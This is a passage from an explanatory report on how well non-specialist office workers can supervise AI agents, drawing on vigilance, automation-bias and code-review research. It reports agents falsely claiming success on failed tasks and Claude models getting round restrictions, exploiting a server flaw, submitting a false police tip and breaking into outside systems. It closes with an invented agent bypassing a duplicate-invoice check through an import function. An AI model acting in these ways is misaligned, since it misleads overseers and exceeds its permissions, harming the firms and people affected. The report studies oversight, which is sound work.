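If the agent's error rate falls from 2% to 0.1%, the clerk will find it harder to take a suspicion seriously. Suppose, as before, that the clerk catches half of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the good invoices. At 2%, the clerk sends back about five good invoices for each wrong one. At 0.1%, the figure is about 100. Somebody has to sort out each false alarm, and after the first few dozen the clerk will probably start to let doubtful invoices through. Flagging fewer invoices is reasonable when errors are rare, but it means that a larger share of the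 remaining errors gets past.

The experiments in which students and managers checked spreadsheets, budgets and job descriptions are a poor guide to a job like this, because the participants were looking for several planted errors in a few documents. At an error rate of 0.1%, the clerk has to look through a week's invoices to find one error.

The best evidence on such low rates comes from *Airport Scanner*, a smartphone game in which players search X-ray images of luggage for illegal items. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analyses millions of these searches. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, as the Association for Psychological Science reports in *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The players had nothing at stake. They also had less practice with the rare items, so some of the misses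 may reflect poor recognition instead of poor attention.

The figures describe how often each kind of item appeared, not how often there was anything to find. An agent may also make many kinds of error. Even at an overall error rate of 2%, wrong tax codes might be fairly common while payments to a fraudster's account almost never happen. The clerk could be good at catching wrong tax codes and still miss a fraudulent payment that could ruin the firm.

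That would change the earlier calculation about a rare $1 million fraud, in which review by a clerk who caught half of all errors gained $200 a day. If the clerk catches only 27%, review prevents about $238 in losses a day instead of $440, slightly less than the $240 it costs. A clerk who is slower to flag errors would also raise fewer false alarms, but that could save at most $60 a day.

The firm is still much better off with the improved agent. At a 2% error rate, a clerk who catches half of the errors lets ten a week through. At 0.1%, even a clerk who catches only 27% lets through fewer than one a week. But the firm would underestimate the remaining errors if it multiplied the agent's new error rate by the clerk's old miss rate.

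### Watching the agent or reviewing its work

A clerk who watches an agent click through the accounting system is doing something like Mackworth's task, because a wrong click is visible only for a moment before the screen changes. But most clerks will probably review finished entries, which stay on the screen until the clerk moves on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same contrast between vigilance experiments, which use brief signals, and medical screening, where the image remains visible. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline over time when signals stay in view.

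The clerk's slow pace helps too. The 1995 meta-analysis predicted almost no loss of sensitivity at the slowest rates when people compared symbols that were all in front of them. The clerk handles less than one invoice a minute, well below the slowest rate in the analysis, and can put the bill next to the entry to compare them.

Large studies of professionals also suggest that time on the task matters less in this kind of work. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 360 specialist readers in English breast-screening centres (*Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, 2016). In these centres, two readers examine the same batches of mammograms. In half of the trial, the second reader read the batch in the opposite order so that the two would not both be at their least alert for the same women. This made no difference to the number of cancers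 found.

In a later exploratory analysis, the readers improved as they worked. After 40 mammograms, they recalled about 28% fewer women for further tests than at the start, based on figures in The ASCO Post, and still found cancers at the same rate. CLAHRC WM, a research centre involved in the work, suggests batches of up to 60. The clerk has 200 invoices, no second reader and much less training than the mammogram readers.

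In *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2020), professional baggage screeners inspected simulated X-ray images for an hour. Their performance did not decline, with or without ten-minute breaks, although the breaks left them less distressed. Changing how often targets appeared did affect how readily they reported one. Breaks are worth giving for the clerk's comfort, but they may not help the clerk catch many more errors.

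The evidence doesn't yet justify dismissing the vigilance decrement, though. *Relationship of Event-Related Potentials to the Vigilance Decrement* lists studies that found it in air traffic control, security-camera monitoring and baggage screening itself, and cites one in which it appeared even though people could correct their answers. An hour without a decline is also weak evidence that people could check invoices for five hours without one. On the other hand, office workers are often interrupted, and a telephone call was one of the things that restored the attention of Mackworth's participants.

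There is a stronger case that the prevalence effect applies to the clerk, since it appears when people work at their own pace. But checking an invoice is different from searching a picture of a cluttered suitcase, which has no obvious stopping point. Comparing an amount with a bill takes a few seconds and has a definite answer, so a clerk who makes every comparison should be fairly well protected. The greater risk may be that the clerk starts skipping comparisons because errors are rare. This is close to automation complacency, which means checking a machine too little because it has been reliable.

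Researchers have begun to look for these changes in people who check AI output, mostly those who work with software. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) examined AI-assisted code review for signs that reviewers were getting used to the work. It found some in their approval rates, which changed steadily rather than suddenly. The language of their comments did not deteriorate, so a manager who judged them by their comments would not have noticed the change.

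People may not notice when their own attention slips. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users of AI agents described staying active without thinking much about the content. For example, they might check that the agent had finished and that the result looked plausible. Some realised only later that they had been checking less. Others had cut back deliberately because the task mattered little or they were short of time. Because these are self-reports, they cannot show how many errors people missed.

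*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes tracking whether a reviewer disagrees with the agent less often over time. This measure is easy to collect, but the disagreement rate would fall whether the clerk had stopped paying attention or the agent had stopped making mistakes. To tell which has happened, a firm needs to know how many errors there were to find. It could, for example, plant some itself.

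## Checking less as the agent proves reliable

A falling disagreement rate is ambiguous, and so is much of the research on whether supervisors check a machine's work or assume it is right. People tend to check a dependable machine less, and many follow it even when they have better evidence in front of them. But some of this is sensible, because an agent that is nearly always right needs less checking than one that is often wrong.

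### Complacency, bias and justified trust

Automation complacency means checking a machine's work too little, and automation bias means following its output instead of looking for evidence oneself. Either can lead to a missed error, but so can tiredness or a reasonable decision to check only some of the work. The table gives four possible reasons why a clerk might approve a £1,780 bill that the agent had entered as £7,180.

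| Explanation | What happened | How a firm could tell |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | The clerk had compared entries with bills for hours and lost concentration | Late in a session, the clerk would miss more of a human colleague's errors too |
| Automation complacency | The clerk left the bill unopened because the agent had been right all week | The clerk opens fewer bills than the agent's error rate justifies |
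| Automation bias | The clerk saw £1,780 on the bill but went with the agent's figure | The clerk would get more of these invoices right without the agent |
| Justified trust | The clerk checks a sample, and this bill wasn't in it | Checking more bills would cost more than it saved |

Complacency and bias overlap, because a clerk who approves an entry without opening the bill is both checking too little and following the agent. Whether reduced checking is complacency or justified trust depends on what counts as "too little". A single missed error can't show that a clerk checked too little, so a firm that calls a clerk complacent after an expensive mistake may be judging with hindsight.

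### Faulty helpers in flight simulators

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people flew a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched for system malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any that it missed. The routine's reliability stayed either high or low for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for the others.

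After about 20 minutes, participants were much worse at detecting a routine's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it kept changing. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, regardless of the routine's reliability.

The experiment compared constant reliability with changing reliability, and some of the constant routines were consistently poor, so it does not show that reliable machines make people careless. An office agent that makes roughly the same number of errors every day has constant reliability. The clerk also has other work, as the participants did when their monitoring suffered. A telephone call may refresh somebody who is only watching a dial, but it may make a clerk who already has several jobs less likely to open the bill.

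The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied automation bias in a similar simulation. They distinguished omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the machine did not report it, from commission errors, in which people follow a wrong instruction from the machine. Skitka's NASA report *Automation* describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates steered while responding to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six others. Skitka told the students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and other instruments were always right.

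Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

These students underrated the aid. On average they guessed that it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. A clerk who says the agent makes many mistakes may therefore still follow it. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. Similarly, some managers in Wiles and colleagues' experiment shifted accountability to an "AI employee" and caught fewer errors.

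Adding a second person did not help either. In another of Skitka's experiments, 144 students worked alone or in pairs, and the pairs made no fewer omission or commission errors. The second student had arithmetic problems to do while monitoring, so the result is a reason not to rely on a busy colleague. A group did catch more errors than one person in Panko's spreadsheet experiment, but each member had first inspected the whole spreadsheet alone.

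In a 2010 review of this research, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that complacency affects experts as well as novices, so the students' inexperience alone doesn't explain the simulator results. They found that complacency arises when several tasks compete for a person's attention, and that simple practice does not overcome it. Automation bias also affects experts, and teams as well as individuals. The clerk's fifteen years in accounts may help them recognise a wrong tax code, but probably won't ensure that they look for one.

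*AI Knows Best?* (2025) found that expertise gave only limited protection against wrong AI suggestions. The experiment gave questions about tutoring to professional tutors and to people recruited online, and some of the questions came with a wrong suggestion from an AI. When participants saw only the AI's answer and it was wrong, about 66% of the tutors' answers were wrong, compared with 75.5% of the online participants' answers.

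Some of those answers would have been wrong anyway, but participants who saw no AI suggestion made significantly fewer mistakes on the same questions, so the wrong suggestions misled people. Without the AI, tutors and online participants did about equally well on these questions. The tutors may therefore have had an advantage because they were more willing to disagree with the AI, which would help a clerk too.

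### What users of coding agents approve

The largest body of data on how people treat agents now comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. Most Claude Code users do software work. For a long time, Claude Code asked for permission by default before running a command or changing a file, and users could turn these prompts off.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when necessary.

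This may be right, but an interruption isn't necessarily a caught error. Users gave missing technical context or a correction in 32% of interruptions. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more input. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in the few months of data was a very heavy user, so the figures may partly reflect differences between users rather than changes in how each user behaves.

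Anthropic also warns that the pattern may not carry over to other work, because software is unusually easy to check. A programmer can run the code to see whether it works, but a clerk has no comparable test for an invoice. If the clerk stops approving each entry and steps in only when something looks wrong, a payment to a closed bank account may go through before there is any sign of a problem.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

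Users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which says "approval fatigue" makes people pay less attention to what they approve. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97% and suggests that many users click through by reflex.

Either figure could also describe careful users of a good agent. If *e* is the share of requests that deserve refusal, and *d* and *f* are the detection rate and the false-alarm rate as before, then

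approval rate = 1 − *e* × *d* − (1 − *e*) × *f*

An approval rate combines how often the agent is wrong, how often the reviewer catches its errors, and how often the reviewer rejects correct work, so it can't show any of the three separately. Suppose four of each day's 200 invoices are wrong. A clerk who finds all four and sends back nothing else approves 98%. A clerk who sends back four at random without reading any also approves 98%, but catches a wrong invoice only about once every twelve or thirteen days.

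The difference between 93% and 97% is just as hard to interpret. The agent may have improved, users may have become less careful, or Anthropic may have counted differently. In the later post, users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, which is one sign that they can be selective. But people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, whereas a permission prompt usually covers a single step in work they have already requested.

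To test how carefully people check an agent's requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what they believed was a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

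Ordinary users reject 3% of prompts. If the testers rejected harmless prompts at about the same rate, then by the end of a long session they were barely distinguishing dangerous commands from safe ones. Anthropic did not publish how often the testers rejected harmless prompts, so we can't tell whether this happened.

The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own projects at risk, so people might be more careful in real work. Some testers may have read the command without seeing the danger. Testers also met it at different points, and those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was replacing manual approval with an automatic check as the default. That check blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, 13.6% is a very low detection rate, and it is much better evidence of poor checking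 than the 97% approval rate.

Unlike Claude Code's prompts, the clerk's approval screen shows invoices that come with a bill to compare them with, and the 200 approvals a day are part of the job rather than an interruption to it. But the screen has the same basic problem as the prompts, because nearly all of the clerk's clicks are on correct invoices.

### Approvals that rise with experience

Reviewing finished code is closer to the clerk's job than approving individual commands is. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 repeat reviewers of code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. Over seven months, the approval rate rose from 30.1% in their earlier reviews to 36.8% in their later ones. Comments per review fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of their reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects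 did not rise.

Yu and colleagues think the reviewers had probably become habituated and were inspecting the code less. But the fall in comments is weak evidence of this, because better code gives a reviewer less to comment on. The comparison with human-written code doesn't rule out an improvement in the agents' code, since all four main agents received updates during 2025. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't directly measure the quality of the agents' code.

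Some evidence counts against the idea that the agents simply improved. Approvals rose with each reviewer's experience but hardly at all with the calendar date, and the submissions did not get smaller. But experience and time are hard to separate, because each reviewer gains experience as time passes. Reviewers may also have learned which jobs an agent does well and given it more of those.

The change was also modest. *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, which uses the same data, puts it at a quarter of a standard deviation, and 28% of the reviewers became less approving. The small size of the change may explain why the wording of their comments showed no decline. Half of the comments had 11 words or fewer, so they had little room to become more perfunctory.

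### The case for checking less

If errors are few and checking is costly, a sensible person will check less as the agent's good record grows, so it may be unfair to treat reduced checking as a failure. In the earlier invoice calculation, for example, full review cost more than it saved.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies this reasoning to people in a flight simulation with one automated task. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention between the tasks, which gives a standard for how much monitoring is enough. When the researchers applied it to earlier data, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it inefficiently, as complacency would suggest. But these people became more efficient over time, which is hard to explain if they were growing complacent.

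Skitka's results also offer some support for relying on a machine. Students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events on average, compared with 83.68 for students without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid was right, and about six fewer on the 12 where it was wrong. If every event matters equally, the aid was worth having despite automation bias. If mistakes on those 12 events were more than about 1.8 times as serious as mistakes on the others, the students would have been better off without it.

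That is a reason to have the aid, but not to follow it without checking. The students could have used its announcements and still glanced at the gauges, which they knew were always right. Checking less is rational only if it saves something worth having, and the students don't seem to have gained anything by it. They steered no better than the students without the aid and reported putting in just as much effort.

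### When it fails

Even when checking less really does save effort, the person who saves the effort may not be the one who pays for the errors. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, build a mathematical model of a worker who chooses how much to hand to an AI and how carefully to verify the result. The worker has no biases and makes the best choice for themselves. The firm has its own gains and losses from the same choice. In simplified form, and ignoring the cost of redoing the work, an invoice is worth checking for the clerk if

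error rate × detection rate × clerk's own cost of a missed error > clerk's effort in checking

The firm would make the same comparison using its own costs. Suppose the agent gets 2% of invoices wrong, the clerk catches half the errors, and a missed error costs the firm $400 and the clerk the equivalent of $100 in trouble and embarrassment. Checking an invoice takes 90 cents' worth of effort. On average, a check is worth $4 to the firm and $1 to the clerk, both more than the effort it takes, so both want it done.

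Suppose an update cuts the agent's error rate to 1.5%. Each check is still worth $3 to the firm but only 75 cents to the clerk, who stops checking. The firm's losses from missed errors rise from $800 to $1,200 a day, while it saves about $240 a day in checking time and false alarms. The firm is therefore roughly $160 a day worse off, even though the agent makes fewer errors.

Huang and colleagues show that small differences in how good the AI is or how well the worker verifies can cause such sudden changes in behaviour. They also find that better AI can make some workers less valuable to the firm. These results are theoretical, and real clerks don't work out the value of each check. Across a whole office the change would probably look gradual, because people would stop checking at different points. But the model shows that a firm can't assume that even perfectly sensible staff will check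 as much as it would like.

The clerk also needs to know the agent's error rate, which is harder to learn when checking less. Suppose the agent still gets 2% of invoices wrong, but the clerk now opens only one bill in ten. In a week of 1,000 invoices, 20 are wrong, and the clerk opens the bills for about two of those and catches one. The clerk may conclude that the error rate is one in 1,000, or 0.1%, when it is really 20 times higher. The other 19 are silent errors, which trigger no warning and so don't lower the clerk's confidence. The clerk may then decide that even one bill in ten is too many to check.

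An agent needs a long record of accurate work before a firm can justify checking it much less often. To be 95% confident that the agent's error rate is below 0.1%, a firm would need to check about 3,000 randomly chosen invoices and find no errors. This assumes that the checker catches every error. If the checker catches only half, the number rises to about 6,000, or six weeks of the agent's output. A clerk who starts checking less after one good week has far too little evidence that the error rate is that low.

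Even a long record of reliable work applies only to the agent and the kind of work that produced it. A new model, a different set of permissions or a supplier who changes the layout of its bills could introduce errors that the clerk has never seen. The clerk may not know that the agent has changed, since a software update can leave the approval screen looking the same. A firm that lets the clerk check less should tell the clerk about each update and have the clerk check more for a while afterwards.

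## Whether a non-specialist can recognise an agent's mistake

A clerk who compares every bill with the agent's entry may still approve a wrong invoice because they don't recognise the mistake. Three kinds of knowledge might help. The clerk has plenty of domain knowledge, such as which tax rate applies to which purchases, but little knowledge of software, such as what a permission allows or why the accounting system might process a request twice. The third kind is experience using agents, of which the clerk has perhaps a few months.

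Domain knowledge probably matters most when the error shows in the finished work, and experience with agents seems to add little. But the main experiment on this tested people who could program. Also, some of an agent's mistakes don't show in the finished work, so a domain expert can't recognise them there.

### People outside software do nearly as well

The most encouraging evidence for office workers comes from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model inferred the user's occupation from the transcript in about 70% of sessions. Anthropic instructed the model not to treat coding as evidence of a coding job, so a lawyer who built a script to find missing clauses in contracts still counted as a lawyer.

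In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached "verified success" 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other occupations. On a looser measure that includes partial success, the figures were 89% and 88%. The ten largest occupational groups all came within seven percentage points of the software group, and managers did slightly better than the software group.

Users' understanding of the task affected success more than their occupation did. The model rated each user from novice to expert at the task, based on how precise their directions were, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether they corrected the agent or the agent corrected them. Novice sessions reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for sessions rated intermediate or higher. These figures compare sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, subject, month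 and broad type of occupation. Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, so a working grasp of the subject may be enough.

Novices also recovered less often when something went wrong. In sessions with errors, failed tests or a frustrated user, novices reached verified success 4% of the time and experts 15%. Novices gave up on 19% of these sessions without producing any code, while everyone else did so in 5% to 7%.

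Anthropic gives the example of an accountant who has never used the programming language Python but counts as an expert at the task. The accountant tells the agent exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce, and notices the unusual month-end case that it gets wrong. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar language counts as a beginner. By this standard, a clerk with fifteen years in accounts should rate well above novice on invoices.

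### What verified success leaves out

A session counted as a verified success only if a model judged from the transcript that the user had achieved their goal and there was at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved code that matched the request, or the user saying that it worked. Many sessions left no hard evidence either way, so the 34% verified success rate doesn't mean that the other two-thirds failed.

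Neither test shows whether the result was correct. Suppose an accountant asks for a script that totals a supplier's bills, and the agent's script ignores refunds. The script's tests include no refunds, so they pass, and the accountant thanks the agent. The session counts as a verified success unless the model reading the transcript spots the problem. If the accountant notices the error and complains, the transcript contains evidence of failure. A session can therefore look more successful when the user misses an error than when the user catches it.

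The five-point gap between occupations is thus compatible with a large difference in missed errors. In 1,000 sessions each, the software group would have 340 verified successes and the others 290. If 10 of the 340 and 60 of the 290 contained errors that nobody noticed, the published figures would be the same. The 10 and the 60 are invented, and the people outside software could just as well have missed fewer errors. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't measure real-world outcomes, such as whether anyone later used the code or threw it away.

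The finding about expertise is also partly circular. Users get a higher expertise rating when they correct the agent or ask it to verify things, which probably also helps the session succeed. The analysis is good evidence that people who direct and correct an agent well get more out of it, but weaker evidence that knowing a lot about invoices makes someone direct and correct it well.

People outside software who use a coding agent may also be unusually comfortable with technology, since they chose the tool themselves, whereas the clerk has to use the agent the firm chose. Experts have more to check than novices. Each prompt in an expert session led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words in a novice session, so the people best able to recognise an error may have to search five times as much text to find it.

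### Thirty-six people and 71 silent errors

*Looks Fine to Me* reports an experiment that directly measured missed errors. The 36 participants, aged 19 to 35, used a coding agent to write short Python programs for tasks such as totalling members' bills and merging timetable slots. They completed two rounds of three tasks. In each round, the agent wrote one correct program, one with an error that the supplied checks caught, and one with a silent error that passed the checks. Participants could read and edit the code, try their own examples and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

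Participants found and fixed 10 of 36 silent errors (27.8%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51.4%) in the second, after seeing how their first three programs had turned out. More of their checks then tested something specific to the task, though they did not check more often. Some also became suspicious. One said that failing a task they thought they had done well made them suspect a trap. That suspicion would be less likely in an ordinary week at work.

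Most people who missed an error had made some effort to check. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the supplied checks. The table shows what went wrong in the 43 cases where the error remained, with an invented equivalent for the clerk.

| What the participant did | Cases | What the clerk might do |
|---|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied checks | 6 | Approve an entry because the accounting system accepted it |
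| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the given example | 23 | Ask the agent whether the invoice is right |
| Tested for a different problem | 5 | Check the tax code when the amount is wrong |
| Produced evidence of the error but misread it | 5 | Have the right bill open and miss the difference |
| Recognised the error but did not fix it | 4 | Send the invoice back and accept a bad correction |

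In 29 of the 43 cases, the participant never tested anything specific to the task. When people did produce evidence that revealed the error, they recognised the error in 30 of 35 cases. Their main difficulty was knowing what to test. This is fairly good news for the clerk, because the supplier's bill already provides the evidence needed to check most invoices.

Some errors were also much easier to catch than others. In the billing task, the agent ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, and nine of 12 people caught the error. Anyone who has returned a purchase knows that a charge and an equal refund should come to zero. In the timetable task, the agent merged two classes if one ended exactly when the next began, and only one of 12 people caught it. People don't need advanced programming skills to see that these are separate classes, but they have to think of trying that case. With only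 12 people per task, the exact rates are unreliable, but the difference between nine and one is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Which knowledge helped

Participants who rated their Python skills higher caught more silent errors. The six beginners resolved 16.7% of them, the 23 intermediate programmers 39.1% and the seven advanced programmers 57.1%. This result only just reached statistical significance. Experience with agents made no detectable difference, and people who often delegated long tasks to AI were no more thorough than people who rarely did. With only 36 participants, though, a modest benefit from experience could easily have gone undetected.

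This result and Anthropic's finding that a software background matters little seem to conflict, but both are consistent with the idea that people catch errors in material they understand. The participants were checking code, so Python was part of the subject matter as well as a software skill. The clerk is checking ledger entries, so knowing about invoices should provide much of the benefit that knowing Python gave the participants.

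A little evidence from other fields suggests that knowing the subject helps people recognise mistakes more than knowing the tool does. In Galletta and colleagues' spreadsheet experiment, accounting expertise helped slightly in finding errors, and spreadsheet experience did not. *Plausible but Wrong*, a case study of agents doing astrophysics, found that the agents often produced physically inconsistent results with no sign that they had detected a problem. A programmer could confirm that the code had run, but would probably need some physics to see that the answer was impossible.

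A better test would compare how many errors clerks and programmers catch in the same invoices entered by an agent. The clerks would probably catch more errors in tax codes and supplier terms. They might catch fewer in a spreadsheet macro or a script, since even the beginners in the Python experiment, who could read and write simple programs, missed most of the silent errors. The same clerk could therefore supervise an agent well when it enters invoices itself and poorly when it writes macros to enter them.

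### Sure of the wrong answer

People who know too little to find an error may also know too little to realise that they need help. In the Python experiment, participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where a silent error remained. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had resolved the error, and seeing the first round's results did not make their confidence more accurate in the second. The less experienced programmers missed more errors but were not correspondingly less confident.

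Asking people how thoroughly they had checked worked better, as long as the researchers compared ratings from the same person. The sixteen participants who caught one silent error and missed the other rated themselves, on average, almost a full point more thorough on the one they caught. Comparing ratings between people was much less useful, because some people simply give themselves higher ratings.

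Participants also spent longer on the errors they caught, an average of 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 for those they missed. Some of the difference must be the time it took to fix the error, so doubling the time per invoice wouldn't necessarily double the detection rate.

Seeing the agent fail may make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent errors (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 (9.1%) when there was one correct task in between. This evidence is only suggestive, because the second figure comes from six people and the overall rate was about the same before and after a visible failure (39% and 40%).

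If the effect is real, it would help the clerk little when errors occur at random. At an error rate of 2%, wrong invoices are about 50 apart on average, so the clerk will usually have gone back to normal long before the next one. The effect would help more with errors that come in clusters, such as when a supplier changes the layout of its bills and the agent misreads every one.

### When the agent reports success

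The clerk would need less knowledge if the agent reliably reported its own failures. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 361 computer tasks in ten kinds of desktop application, which is closer to office work than writing Python. The agent, built on qwen3.7-plus, averaged 82.9 out of 100, compared with 72.4 for a human reference group.

The agent failed to complete 71 tasks in full. In 64 of these (90%), it reported success at the end, and in 61 of the 64 it mentioned no obstacle. Of the other seven attempts, six ran out of steps and a content filter stopped one. The agent had an explicit option to declare failure, but never used it in about 9,100 calls to the model. Kumar and colleagues found no evidence that it was deliberately deceiving anyone.

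A clerk who read "done" at the end of a run would have learned almost nothing about whether this agent had completed the task. The agent had completed 267 of the 331 tasks on which it reported success, or 80.7%, barely more than the 80.3% it completed across all tasks.

The agent could often recognise an impossible task. A check before it began work rejected 20 of the 27 impossible tasks and none of the possible ones. Its notes during the work also contained signs of trouble, such as "Wait, I've been going in circles." Remarks about changing approach or being stuck appeared in 59 of the 71 failed runs, but also in 131 of the 290 successful ones. If a clerk had stopped every run that contained such a remark, more than two-thirds of the stopped runs would otherwise have succeeded.

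Failed runs were also 2.4 times as long as successful ones, which a clerk could notice without understanding the software. But the automatic alarm that Kumar and colleagues built from signs like these caught only 42% of failures and gave false alarms on about 7% of successful runs. It did poorly on quick failures that left few signs. A misread digit on an invoice would probably be one of those, since misreading a number would not slow the agent down.

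These figures come from one agent, and others may report their failures more often. But Kumar and colleagues saw the same pattern in a much weaker agent, whose reports of success were correct only 45% of the time. Until a firm has tested its own agent, the clerk should take "done" to mean only that the agent has stopped.

### The worst failures may be the hardest to notice

Some mistakes are hard to recognise because they concern how the agent did the work. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used 163,487 Reddit posts about agents to list 23 ways agents depart from what their users expect. They then asked 73 experienced users, mostly software engineers and researchers, to read short scenarios and rate how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice.

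People tended to rate the more serious failures as harder to notice. The rank correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. Failures that were both serious and hard to notice included bypassing a security control, taking an important action without asking, and reporting an action that the agent never took. In an accounts department, for example, the agent might record that it had confirmed a supplier's new bank details by email when it had sent no email. The clerk would see a correct-looking supplier record and a note of the confirmation, and would have to search the sent messages to discover that the email didn't exist.

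The study measured opinions, so it can't show how often people would catch these failures. The correlation may also arise partly because people consider a failure more serious if they expect to miss it. That would still matter to a firm, but it wouldn't show that agents' worst mistakes are especially hard to spot.

Another problem with asking people what they have noticed is that they cannot report failures they missed. Thirteen of 16 participants said they had experienced an agent being too flattering or apologetic, while only one of 14 reported an agent exposing private information. Leaks may be much rarer than flattery, but flattery is also visible on the screen. People who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than did people who only thought it plausible, perhaps because the second group included those who had missed it.

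People also have trouble recalling an agent's mistakes without a prompt. When Mittal and colleagues asked 73 participants to recall a time an agent had let them down, only 36 described a specific failure of this kind. Between them they mentioned 14 of the 23 types, but after participants read scenarios, each type was recognised from experience by at least one of them. A firm that asks its clerks which mistakes the agent makes should show them examples, and shouldn't assume that a mistake nobody mentions never happens.

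### Specialists have trouble too

Anthropic's staff know far more about software and agents than a typical office worker, but they still took a long time to find or report some of the things agents did. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get round limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic says the cases it has found so far had minimal real-world impact.

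According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages when, on 18 July, it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. It indicated that it might have information about a real case. The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, a date given in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

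The notification came 81 days after the tip. Anthropic may have spent some of that time investigating after it found the tip, so the error may have gone undetected for less than 81 days. Anybody who read the form would have known that an AI shouldn't send the police a tip about a murder, so the hard part must have been finding the error among everything else the models had done, rather than recognising it.

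Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows the scale of that problem. It covers separate cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. Anthropic used an AI agent to search roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts of runs with internet access, and in August Anthropic discovered a fourth incident, which dated from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, more than any team of experts could have read, and Claude reviewed 9.2 million of them.

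A clerk with 200 invoices a day has an easier search than this, and can recognise a wrong tax code at least as well as an AI researcher can. The other three behaviours in Anthropic's October report would be harder for a clerk to recognise. A clerk who saw in the agent's log that it had fetched a page through a link-shortening service would probably not know that it was evading a limit. Anthropic describes most of the behaviours as "persistence", which, according to Fortune, it defines as when Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping". A person has to know about the restriction to recognise that the agent is working around it.

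Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access in its internal tests. This response did not rely on its staff becoming better at spotting such behaviour. A firm can similarly remove permissions that the agent doesn't need, which protects the firm against some mistakes that the clerk would never recognise.

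### A credit note and a skipped check

Two invented errors illustrate the limits of the clerk's knowledge. In one, a supplier takes back damaged goods and sends a credit note for £600. It has the same layout as the supplier's bills, and the agent enters it as a bill. The firm's recorded debt to the supplier should fall by £600 but rises by £600, so it is £1,200 too high.

The clerk has a good chance of catching the agent's mistake. They know what a credit note is, they may remember the damaged delivery, and the words "credit note" are at the top of the document. A software engineer who has never worked in accounts might check the supplier, date and amount, find that they all match, and approve the entry. The agent's mistake is similar to the ignored refunds in the Python experiment, which most participants caught.

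In the other example, the accounting system's entry screen rejects any invoice number already on file, so that nobody can pay the same bill twice. One morning the screen keeps freezing. The agent finds that it can post invoices through the system's import function instead. The firm installed that function years ago to load old records, and it doesn't check for duplicates. The agent posts all 200 invoices that way and keeps using the import function afterwards.

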